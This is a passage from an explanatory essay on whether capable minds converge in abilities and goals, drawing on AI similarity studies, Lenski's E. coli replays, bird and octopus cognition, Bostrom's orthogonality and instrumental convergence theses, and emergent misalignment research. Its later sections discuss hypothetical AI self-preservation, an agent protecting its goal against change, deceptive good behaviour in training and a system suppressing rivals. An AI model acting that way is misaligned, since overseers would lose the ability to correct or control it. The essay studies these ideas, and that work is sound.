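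Neither study separates capability from shared data. Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but mention shared data sources and AI-written training text as possibilities. To show that capability is the cause, a study would at least have to find that stronger models agree more than weaker ones on the same requests.

### Networks that set their own size

Engineers normally fix a network's size before training. In *FlowGenesis*, Kazanskii (2026) let small networks change their own size, which makes it possible to test whether the initial size matters.

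The method tracks how much each unit's average activity changes from one batch of data to the next. If a unit's activity keeps changing a lot, the method may split it into two. If its activity stays both low and steady, the method may remove it. Kazanskii tried four initial sizes for each of three tasks, with five seeds for each size:

| Task | Initial number of units | Average final number |
|---|---|---|
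| Classifying pictures of clothes | 20 to 160 | 51 to 62 |
| Classifying small photographs | 50 to 400 | 60 to 64 |
| Classifying news articles | 20 to 160 | 57 to 64 |

Networks that began with an eightfold difference in size ended at almost the same size. On the clothing task, networks with different initial sizes gave the same answer for about 91% of images, about as often as networks that differed only in their seeds. Some effects of initial size remained. Networks that began with 20 units ended with 38% of the possible connections between units, compared with 24% for those that began with 160.

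Kazanskii calls this behaviour "attractor-like" but says the results don't prove that an attractor exists. The training runs were finite, and units continued to appear and disappear after the total had settled. Kazanskii also gives mathematical conditions under which differences in initial size would shrink, but hasn't shown that the full method meets them.

A simplified rule shows how such a process can bring networks of different initial sizes towards the same size. If every check adds 10 units and removes 20% of the existing ones, a network of 50 units stays the same size because it gains 10 and loses 10. Networks with 20 and 160 units both move towards 50, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth at each check. If the rule added 30 units instead, both would move towards 150.

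The actual method also depends heavily on its settings. A unit can split only after it has changed by a set amount. When Kazanskii raised that amount from 0.15 to 0.45, the average final size on the clothing task fell from about 155 units to 20. The task was the same, so its difficulty alone can't have determined the networks' final size. The usual size also wasn't clearly the best, since splitting randomly chosen units produced networks of about 141 units that were slightly more accurate.

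FlowGenesis shows that networks grown under the same rule converge in size, but not that capable networks need a particular size. If the growth rule counts as a starting condition, the result supports both views, because the final size depended heavily on the rule and hardly at all on the initial size.

### Separating ability from shared data

Why AI models are alike matters to developers who use one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If shared data cause those mistakes, developers could train the judge on different text, but this would help much less if ability causes them.

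To find out, researchers could train models of several sizes on two bodies of text with no documents in common. All the text should predate modern chatbots, so that no model learns from another's output. Some pairs of models would learn from the same documents and others from separate ones, with the same architecture and amount of training. The results might look like this, with invented values of κ:

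| Training documents | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Separate, if ability is enough | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Separate, if models must share documents | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two training sets with no documents in common can still repeat the same popular myths. Researchers could plant different false claims in each set and count the errors that match them, which would show how much models copy from their data. If large models trained on different sets also shared errors that appeared in neither set, copying couldn't explain those errors.

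The researchers should repeat the experiment with different architectures. Automated architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best, would reduce the influence of engineers who copy one another. But someone sets the range of designs in advance, as Kazanskii notes, and a search that can only rearrange attention layers will always produce a design that uses attention. A better test would run several searches from very different initial designs and include components that current chips run slowly. It would also score designs by the number of operations they need instead of their running time, so that a design didn't win because it suited current chips.

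Models trained on separate documents would still learn from human writing, so researchers should also train a group on data that nobody wrote, such as instrument readings or records of a simulated world. They could then have this group and the language models predict the same simple physical events, described in numbers for the first and in words for the second. If both groups made the same unusual mistakes, and did so more often as they became more capable, shared human text couldn't be the reason. If their mistakes differed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two kinds of data might contain different information about the events.

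## What evolution shows about repeated intelligence

Today's AI systems share so much text and design that their similarity is weak evidence about capable minds in general. Animal lineages have been separate for much longer. Crows and apes last had a common ancestor about 320 million years ago, and octopuses are far more distantly related to both. Yet all three can learn and solve problems in ways that people recognise as intelligent. How much this proves depends on whether evolution would turn out the same way twice, which biologists have long disputed.

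### The tape of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point and letting it run again, like a tape. He expected a completely different living world. His main example was the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old. Gould believed its animals had a wider range of basic body plans than all the animals alive today, and that luck largely decided which of them left descendants. He accepted that natural selection rules out many outcomes, but thought it leaves a great many others open. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

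They also point out that Gould described the replay in two ways. In one, it starts from identical conditions, so only chance events can change the result, as with two training runs that differ only in their random seeds. In the other, he asked what would happen if the starting conditions changed slightly.

Gould had relied on the work of palaeontologists who studied the Burgess Shale. One of them, Simon Conway Morris, came to the opposite conclusion, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." His evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. For example, his paper *Evolution* (2010) notes that bacteria and archaea, two major groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming.

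According to Blount and colleagues, this argument depends on the assumptions that the same problems keep arising, that each has only a few good solutions, and that lineages reliably evolve them. Cao and Yamins's principle that hard tasks have few solutions would support only the second assumption. A lineage can also get stuck with a poor solution because every small change makes it worse.

Gould and Conway Morris could both be right about different things. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton observe in *Convergent minds* that Gould's thesis was mainly about animal bodies. A replay of evolution might produce animals with very unfamiliar bodies but familiar mental abilities.

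### How one population came to use citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later.

The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their flasks also contain about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use for growth when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe for a different kind of experiment. Later laboratories copied the recipe, though they didn't need so much citrate.

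After about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in one population began to grow on citrate. They made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% at generation 32,500, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. By generation 33,000 they were the majority, and the population had grown several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had acquired the ability by generation 65,000.

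There were two possible explanations. The necessary mutation might be so rare that it happened only once, in which case it could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might be a more ordinary mutation that was useful only after certain earlier ones. If rarity was the whole explanation, restarting the population from an early sample should work as well as restarting it from a late one.

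In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen *E. coli* to test whether a population's ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen had depended on its earlier evolution. Across several experiments, they ran thousands of replays from samples taken at 16 points in the population's history. The ability reappeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, and even then it was rare.

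No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. Assuming any such mutant would have been detected, they arise at a rate below about 1 in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95% confidence. Tests of 60 strains from the first 15,000 generations also found none. So at least one change before generation 20,000 had made citrate use more likely to evolve. No cell could use citrate yet, so selection can't have favoured that change for its later effect on citrate use.

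### Why the ability was so hard to reach

The first step towards using citrate was a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for another molecule, such as succinate, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to a DNA switch that turns it on in oxygen. The cells could then take in a little citrate but lost succinate in the process. A later mutation let them bring the succinate back in, so they could keep exchanging it for citrate until the citrate was gone.

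Leon and colleagues added an equivalent of the first step to bacteria from different stages of the experiment and tested whether it helped them compete. It gave an advantage of about 2% to the strain in which it had originally evolved. To their surprise, it also seemed to help the ancestor from 1988, by about 1%, though this was close to the smallest difference they could detect. But it harmed 11 of 23 later strains, reducing the competitive fitness of five of them by more than 20%.

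The ancestor therefore probably had a route to citrate use that didn't harm the cell enough to block it. The obstacle was competition, because many mutations early in the experiment greatly improved growth on glucose. If such a mutation makes a lineage grow by an extra 10% per generation, while the first step towards citrate use adds 1%, the glucose lineage will have grown about 5,000 times as much as the other after 100 generations. The citrate lineage will probably have died out before it can acquire the second mutation.

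Some of the successful glucose mutations then made the first step towards citrate use harmful, which narrowed what the population could easily reach. Later mutations widened it by making that step slightly helpful again, and by then the glucose improvements had slowed down. Leon and colleagues also describe signs of a second helpful change. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lasting branches. Samples from all three could evolve citrate use, but those from the branch that originally evolved it did so more often.

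This is good evidence that history can change which outcomes are likely, but it doesn't show that citrate use was ever impossible. Blount and colleagues report that other researchers have obtained new citrate-using mutants of *E. coli* through long and intense selection for that ability. In the terms used earlier, citrate use is in the reachable set of *E. coli* under some processes, but Lenski's procedure very rarely produces it.

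### What other replays have found

In most other respects, Lenski's twelve populations changed in similar ways. All grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Many acquired mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. Most are about equally fit in the conditions in which they evolved, but their fitness differs much more on other foods. Neural networks can similarly fit the training data equally well but disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

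An experiment by Travisano and colleagues, which Blount and colleagues describe, comes close to the test proposed earlier of whether a starting point has lasting effects. The researchers took one strain from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each strain and kept all 36 on maltose, a different sugar, for 1,000 generations. The strains differed greatly at first in how well they grew on maltose, but their fitness quickly converged.

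Fitness is only one feature, though, and genetic differences often remain in such experiments. Fitness doesn't always converge either. The 2018 review surveyed 51 laboratory studies, in which convergence seemed less complete when populations had been apart for longer or had adapted to conditions that differed more. This pattern is tentative because the studies were too varied for a formal statistical summary.

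In another set of replays, Woods and colleagues asked why one lineage in a Lenski population had beaten a rival that was fitter early on. The eventual winners were more likely to acquire very beneficial mutations. As with the two networks that drew the same skull, the lineages' early performance was a poor guide to how they could develop later.

Later work also found effects of history. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* that a population's past can restrict how it diversifies. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* found both repetition and dependence on history in how bacteria adapted after using up their food.

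The two findings are compatible. Suppose mutation B helps only cells that already have mutation A. If every population acquires A first, they will all end up with both, even though B depends on what came before. An outcome can therefore depend on history and still happen every time, if that history repeats.

### Crows and apes

Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet of tissue that covers much of a mammal's brain. The corresponding part of a bird's forebrain is mostly clusters of neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), this structure led anatomists a century ago to suggest that much of bird behavior is reflexive.

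Behavioural experiments have shown that some birds rival mammals in several abilities. These include making tools, reasoning about causes, handling abstract numbers and preparing for the future, according to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*. New Caledonian crows shape twigs into tools for pulling insects out of holes, much as chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites.

These abilities achieve similar things, but a crow and a chimpanzee might solve the same problem in different ways. The comparison is also somewhat biased, because researchers tend to test animals for abilities that people already associate with intelligence. Such tests are more likely to reveal what crow minds share with ours than how they differ.

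Birds and mammals process sensory information with a similar circuit in the pallium, a brain region that includes the neocortex in mammals. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. A second group combines information, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Harvey Karten noticed this similarity and proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* calls this view the equivalent cell hypothesis.

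Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by studying how the circuit forms in embryos. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.) The researchers injected embryos with a chemical label that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after the injection kept the label, which showed where neurons of different ages ended up.

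| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Order in which its neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Upper | Output neurons early, combining neurons last |
| Chick, main sensory circuit | Lower | Input neurons first |
| Chick, second sensory circuit | Upper | No fixed order |
| Gecko, upper circuit | Upper | Output neurons first |
| Gecko, lower circuit | Lower | Input neurons first |

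The gecko results come from too few embryos for statistical tests. But the chick results alone show that a similar circuit can develop in a different place and order than in the mouse.

The cells differ too. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues sorted early-forming neurons from chicks and mice into groups by their gene activity. Among excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, four of the six groups consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, was so one-sided. Inhibitory neurons are also similar in turtles, amphibians and even lampreys, so mammals and birds very probably inherited them from a common ancestor. Entrenchment may explain why they have changed so little.

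Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues mapped the cell types in the chicken's pallium in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), a companion study in the same issue of *Science*. Comparisons with mice and lizards again revealed similar circuits made from different neurons. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have converged in abilities and in the plan of a sensory circuit, but not in the layout of the pallium, the types of excitatory neuron or how the circuit develops.

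The circuit develops differently in birds and mammals, but it is less certain that they evolved it independently. The case for independent evolution depends on the assumption that if both groups had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor, they would also have kept the way it develops. That is true of another brain structure, the cerebellum, but it may not be true in general. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that the common ancestor might already have had the circuit, and that only its development changed afterwards. They consider this unlikely, partly because nobody has found such a circuit in amphibians.

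They also suggest that the same circuit might have evolved twice because different species face the same physical laws and need to process information efficiently, which may leave few good arrangements. They simulated growing networks and found that the actual order of neuron formation in each species scored higher on one mathematical measure than other orders did. This is weak support, since the simulated neurons were connected at random and the score doesn't measure how well an animal sees or learns.

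### The octopus

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have no pallium, their central brain surrounds the gullet, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Yet they learn from experience, explore unfamiliar objects and can work out how to open containers to get food. Like vertebrates, they have camera-like eyes, in which a single lens focuses light on a sheet of light-sensitive cells.

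Octopuses and vertebrates have converged in some abilities and in the overall design of their eyes, but their nervous systems are laid out very differently. Their behaviour can't show whether they share any particular type of circuit. An animal can behave in ways familiar to us even if its brain is very different from ours, but *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* treated the familiar behaviour of crows and octopuses as a sign that there is only one way to be intelligent.

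The more broadly an outcome is described, the more often evolution seems to have repeated it. Blount and colleagues list octopuses among the animals whose way of life has evolved only once, along with elephants, chameleons and the human lineage. The octopus is unique as a whole animal, but its eyes and problem-solving are examples of convergence with ours. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings have different structures.

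### How independent the cases are

Biologists sometimes treat each convergence as a repeat of the same experiment. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, accept that convergences can work this way but argue that some are better evidence than others. One difficulty is that converging lineages may share genes and ways of developing that make the same outcome likely in all of them.

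Suppose intelligence can evolve only after an early change that has a 1% chance of happening. Lineages with the change have a 90% chance of becoming intelligent. If ten lineages inherit the change from one ancestor, about nine will become intelligent. A biologist who treated them as ten independent trials would put the chance of intelligence at about 90%, but the chance for a lineage that starts before the change is only 0.9%. The nine successes are good evidence about what happens after the change, but they don't show how likely the change itself was.

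Comparing crows with apes is like restarting Lenski's population from generation 20,000, because both lineages began with a common ancestor that already had a pallium, a thalamus and several kinds of neuron. Octopuses and vertebrates split much earlier, so comparing them gives better evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on vertebrate brains. But even they inherited neurons and many genes from a common ancestor. Squid and mice, for instance, both use versions of the gene *Pax6* when their eyes develop.

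Blount and colleagues find that closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do. Evolution could therefore be fairly predictable within a group and still depend on accidents in the group's early history. In that case, some examples of convergence would support Gould, because the lineages became alike through their shared history.

Another difficulty is that biologists notice successes much more easily than failures. Sabre teeth have evolved at least five times among mammals. That is nearly every time if only six lineages of predators ever faced conditions that favour such teeth, but about 1% of the time if 500 did. Nobody knows how many did. Losos, who co-wrote the review, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that there is little use in simply adding more examples to the lists of traits that did and didn't converge.

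Failures to evolve intelligence are just as hard to count. Most animal lineages haven't acquired the abilities of crows or apes, but many may never have lived in conditions where a large brain was worth the energy it uses. New Zealand, which has no native land mammals except bats, gives some idea of what a different start can do. Its animals came to include kiwis, giant flightless moas and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. None of its lineages evolved into anything like an ape, though this is one set of islands with a limited history.

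In *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell (2020) defends part of Gould's thesis about bodies but argues that minds are different. Powell sees complex cognition as a repeatable result of evolution that may be common wherever complex animals exist, but considers the abilities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, more accidental and probably rare. The evidence for repeatability is reasonably good for learning and flexible problem-solving, which have appeared in lineages as distant as crows and octopuses. That evidence doesn't extend to human-level intelligence, which is known from only one lineage.

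A single case of human-level intelligence is compatible with almost any probability of its evolving. Perhaps other lineages would have reached it with more time, or perhaps humans now occupy the way of life that would have favoured it. Lenski's populations, by contrast, live in separate flasks, so success in one can't prevent success in another. Our own existence doesn't help us estimate the probability, because only a species with that kind of intelligence can ask how often it evolves. Any species that asks will find at least one example, whether the chance was 90% or one in a billion.

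## Whether goals converge along with abilities

Crows and chimpanzees have evolved similar problem-solving abilities, and separately trained neural networks often represent the same items as similar. Neither fact shows that capable minds end up wanting the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that capable agents could have almost any final goal, but that many of them would take similar steps towards their different goals.

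### Possible goals and likely goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choice.

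Arbital separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself requires. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a lot of them, and a mind that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning. (Even for a fortune, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so the thesis excludes goals like that.)

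This is a good argument that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but it doesn't show that any real process is likely to produce one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often slide from the first claim to the second. When the writer polled readers, 14 of 16 said the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The polls are tiny, but they suggest that even people who know the term disagree about what it means.

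Bostrom expects some goals to be more likely than others. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. According to the essay on the 2.5 theses, the opposite result may occur in practice because nearly all developers want systems with goals people find acceptable. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both predictions.

### The same steps towards different goals

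Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is one example, since an agent that still exists next year can usually do more for its goal than one that doesn't.

Two hypothetical agents each have ten years and 100 units of computing power, which doubles every year they reinvest it. One wants to make paperclips and the other wants to calculate digits of pi. The best plan for each is to reinvest for nine years, reach 51,200 units, and use them all for its goal in the tenth. An observer would see no difference between the agents during the first nine years.

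Together, the two theses imply that capable agents may have similar sub-goals but different final goals. Similar behavior would then be weak evidence of similar final goals, at least until the agents no longer need the same things.

This convergence also has limits. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, so an agent that only wants to finish today's crossword has little reason to care whether it exists tomorrow.

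### Why a capable agent might protect its goal

An agent that judges every plan by its present goal will judge changes to that goal the same way. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill after taking it. Similarly, an agent that wants to make paperclips, and expects to make 1,000 if it keeps that goal but only 10 if it starts caring about human welfare instead, will keep its goal.

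On this view, the starting point matters more as ability grows, because a more capable agent is better at foreseeing and preventing threats to its goal. If two agents begin with different goals, greater ability would keep those goals different.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change its own final goals:

- **Trust.** If the paperclip agent could make 1,500 paperclips by working with a partner who insists that it value keeping promises for their own sake, it has a reason to adopt that value.
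- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Goals about goals.** An agent may want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- **Storage.** If part of a goal is expensive to store and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may discard it.

The argument also assumes that the agent has some control over how it changes. Unlike Gandhi, who can refuse a pill, a network can't refuse a step of gradient descent. It could have indirect control if it behaved well in training to preserve some other aim, as in Hubinger's account of deception, but only if it already had a stable aim and understood its training. So even if goal protection works, the goals that last may be the ones a system has when it first becomes able to protect them, which may differ from the ones it started with.

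### If goals and beliefs don't come apart

Goal protection assumes that an agent's goal is separate from its beliefs, so it can keep the goal while revising the beliefs. Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that the two are so separate. Her obliqueness thesis, which the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on, is that values depend partly on an agent's concepts, language and architecture. Some values therefore change as the agent's understanding grows, though different agents need not end up with the same ones.

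For example, suppose an agent wants there to be as many fish as possible and counts whales as fish, then learns that they aren't. It could go on counting whales, stop counting them, or decide that it really wanted more animals in the sea. All three are reasonable ways to continue the old goal, so an instruction to preserve that goal no longer determines what the agent should do.

An observer can't always separate goals from beliefs by watching behaviour either. Suppose one person thinks a flood has a 2% chance of happening and counts it as a loss of 100, while another thinks it has a 1% chance and counts it as a loss of 200. Both expect to lose 2, so both will pay up to 2 for insurance. An observer can't tell from their insurance choices how their beliefs or values differ.

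How much this matters depends on the mind's design. If a chess program has separate code for scoring positions, improving its search for moves doesn't change how it scores them, and the program never needs a new way to describe the board. A trained network may have no such separate part, and an agent in the real world often needs new ways to describe it. The obliqueness thesis also doesn't specify how far goals move. If they move only a little, agents that start with different goals will still end up with different ones.

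A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* raises a simpler objection to the strong orthogonality thesis, that some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world. For example, a mind without the concept of money can't want to be rich. Bostrom's exception for very simple systems already covers much of this. Another comment suggests that agents may all come to value cooperation if their whole environment is a repeated game that rewards lasting cooperation more than cheating.

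### Whether competition favours some goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes the idea that environments favour certain goals much further. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that strange minds are possible, but disputes that an agent that can improve itself will stay bound to a crude goal it picked up in training. It argues that when agents compete in rich environments, those that value intelligence, knowledge and keeping their options open will tend to beat those that value something like paperclips. Any goal that minds converged on would then be the growth of intelligence itself, with no guarantee that the result would be good for people.

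The main reason it gives is that a crude goal takes computation to maintain. A paperclip maximiser must keep its idea of a paperclip coherent through every change in its understanding of physics, and reject changes that would make its motives more adaptive, while defending itself against rivals without these burdens. If the maximiser and a rival start at the same size, and the rival grows by 10% a year while the maximiser grows by 9%, the rival will be about 96 times as large after 500 years.

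Arbital's page on orthogonality replies that a paperclip maximiser can see that science and resources will lead to more paperclips, so it will pursue them as effectively as an agent that values them for their own sake. In the earlier example, the agents that wanted paperclips and digits of pi grew at the same speed for nine years. *No Strong Orthogonality* answers that this shows only that an agent can do science without valuing it, not that its goal will survive centuries of competition and changes in understanding.

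The dispute depends partly on how the resources needed to keep a goal grow with the agent's size. If keeping a goal takes 10 units of computing power, that is 1% of an agent's power if it has 1,000 units but only 0.001% if it has a million. A fixed amount would soon stop mattering. The argument works only if the amount rises roughly in line with the agent's size, and the essay gives no estimate of it.

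Competition might not favour intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of fast, simple agents could beat a few very clever ones. Others argued that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* also starts from competition, and compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which will sooner or later fall over. But in that paper, the AI best at continuing to exist wins. Two arguments from selection therefore lead to different final goals, which suggests that the goal selection favours depends on the environment.

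The arguments also assume that competition continues. A single system might get so far ahead that it could suppress every rival and then pursue any goal. *No Strong Orthogonality* calls this the strongest objection. It replies that such a system would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises, and that intelligence helps with all three. That is probably true, but it gives the system a reason to be intelligent only as a means to its goals. Without rivals, nothing would eliminate a system whose final goal was to make paperclips.

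Some commenters thought the essay didn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis was never about which goals would win a competition. Another objected to the suggestion that a brilliant agent would abandon its goal after noticing that the goal was an accident of training. People know that many of their values are accidents of evolution, and they still care about them.

The essay lists results that would count against its view:

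- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, rigid targets in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AI systems.
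- One system locks in a crude goal before selection has time to act. (The essay says this would make its view less comforting, even if the view were true in the long run.)

Nobody has yet observed an AI system that freely redesigns itself over many generations, so most of these tests are still out of reach.

### Minds that rebuild themselves

Some people who work on alignment argue that a mind could lose its goals even without rivals. A highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge. The deepest kind of new knowledge changes a mind's concepts and methods as well as its beliefs, and eventually changes parts that once looked like its fixed core. If strong pressures act on every part of a mind in this way, no part of it, including its goals, will last unless something preserves it.

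Suppose a goal has a 99% chance of surviving each major revision. Its chance of surviving 100 revisions is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%. But if the mind notices and repairs 99 out of 100 of these losses, the chance of surviving 500 revisions rises to about 95%.

The argument is therefore compatible with goal protection. Under this argument, a goal persists only if something causes it to, and an agent guarding its goal would be such a cause. A goal that nothing protected would disappear, however early the mind acquired it. The argument doesn't establish which goals would replace it, so minds that rebuild themselves might diverge as easily as they converge.

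The argument depends on an unstated premise that the changes reach every part of the mind. One objection is that a system which updates probabilities by a fixed rule can change all its beliefs and keep the rule. Defenders reply that the part we can write down as the core of a mind may not be what drives it. A practical objection for AI systems is that developers might keep control of how a system revises its goals, in which case it would not be free to rebuild itself this way.

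### Measuring what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes in all, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers then tried to give each outcome a score, or utility, that would predict the model's choices. Each score has an average μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

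Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would do this for 25% of groups of three options, but the largest models did it for less than 1%. In free-form questions about which of several things to save or choose, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

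Larger models also had more similar utilities, even across different model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping pretraining data, in which case this is another similarity that comes from similar starting conditions. Some of the similarity could also be a side effect of larger models being more consistent. If two models have identical preferences but half of the variation in each one's scores is noise, the correlation between their scores will be only 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the preferences haven't changed.

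The researchers also looked for preferences one might expect from instrumental convergence. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion, but this preference didn't increase with model size. Larger models were more strongly opposed to coercive power. Goal protection matched the theory most closely, since larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resisting change.

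The same researchers deliberately changed a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly from US census data and changed the model's utilities to match the assembly's, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. So further intervention can alter these preferences, regardless of what the model says about keeping them. The study compared finished models, so it can't show how much of each model's utilities came from early training.

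Critics mostly accept that models answer such questions consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and animals. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. But when the researchers tested behaviour, they found a gap between what models said they preferred and what motivated them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other work in which models' stated and revealed preferences differed substantially and their apparent consistency depended on how researchers asked.

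*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) raises another problem, arguing that a model's preferences change with the setting in which it is deployed. It notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistency as random. If a model chose A over B 90% of the time as a medical assistant and 10% of the time as a shop assistant, a survey that averaged over both settings would record indifference, although the model had a strong preference in each.

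A model can also rank items consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $10 for a mug and $15 for a lamp, they should pay $5 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The models' answers departed so far from this rule that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, though, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

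Together, these studies are evidence that language models' stated preferences become more orderly, and probably more alike, as the models improve. They are much weaker evidence that the models have final goals, because a final goal should guide behaviour across settings.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A short period of later training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour well beyond that subject, which would be unexpected if early training fixed its aims. Betley and colleagues found such a change, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and then asked it unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When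 the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about whoever would write it, not on the code alone.

Other data can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. This cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and made the model more honest on a separate test than it was originally. The fine-tuned model evidently still represented honesty in much the same way, even though its behaviour had changed.

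The persona study suggests that the new behaviour was available before fine-tuning began. Its researchers found a small set of directions in the original model's activity that were shared by misalignment from fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Narrow training seems to have made the model adopt a character it could already produce, much as a reward can strengthen only behaviour that a system already tries.

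Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that the starting point matters. A model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They then varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but was better aligned more broadly, and found no strong example. In Hubinger's terms this looks like low path dependence within fine-tuning, but they tried these schedules on only one task.

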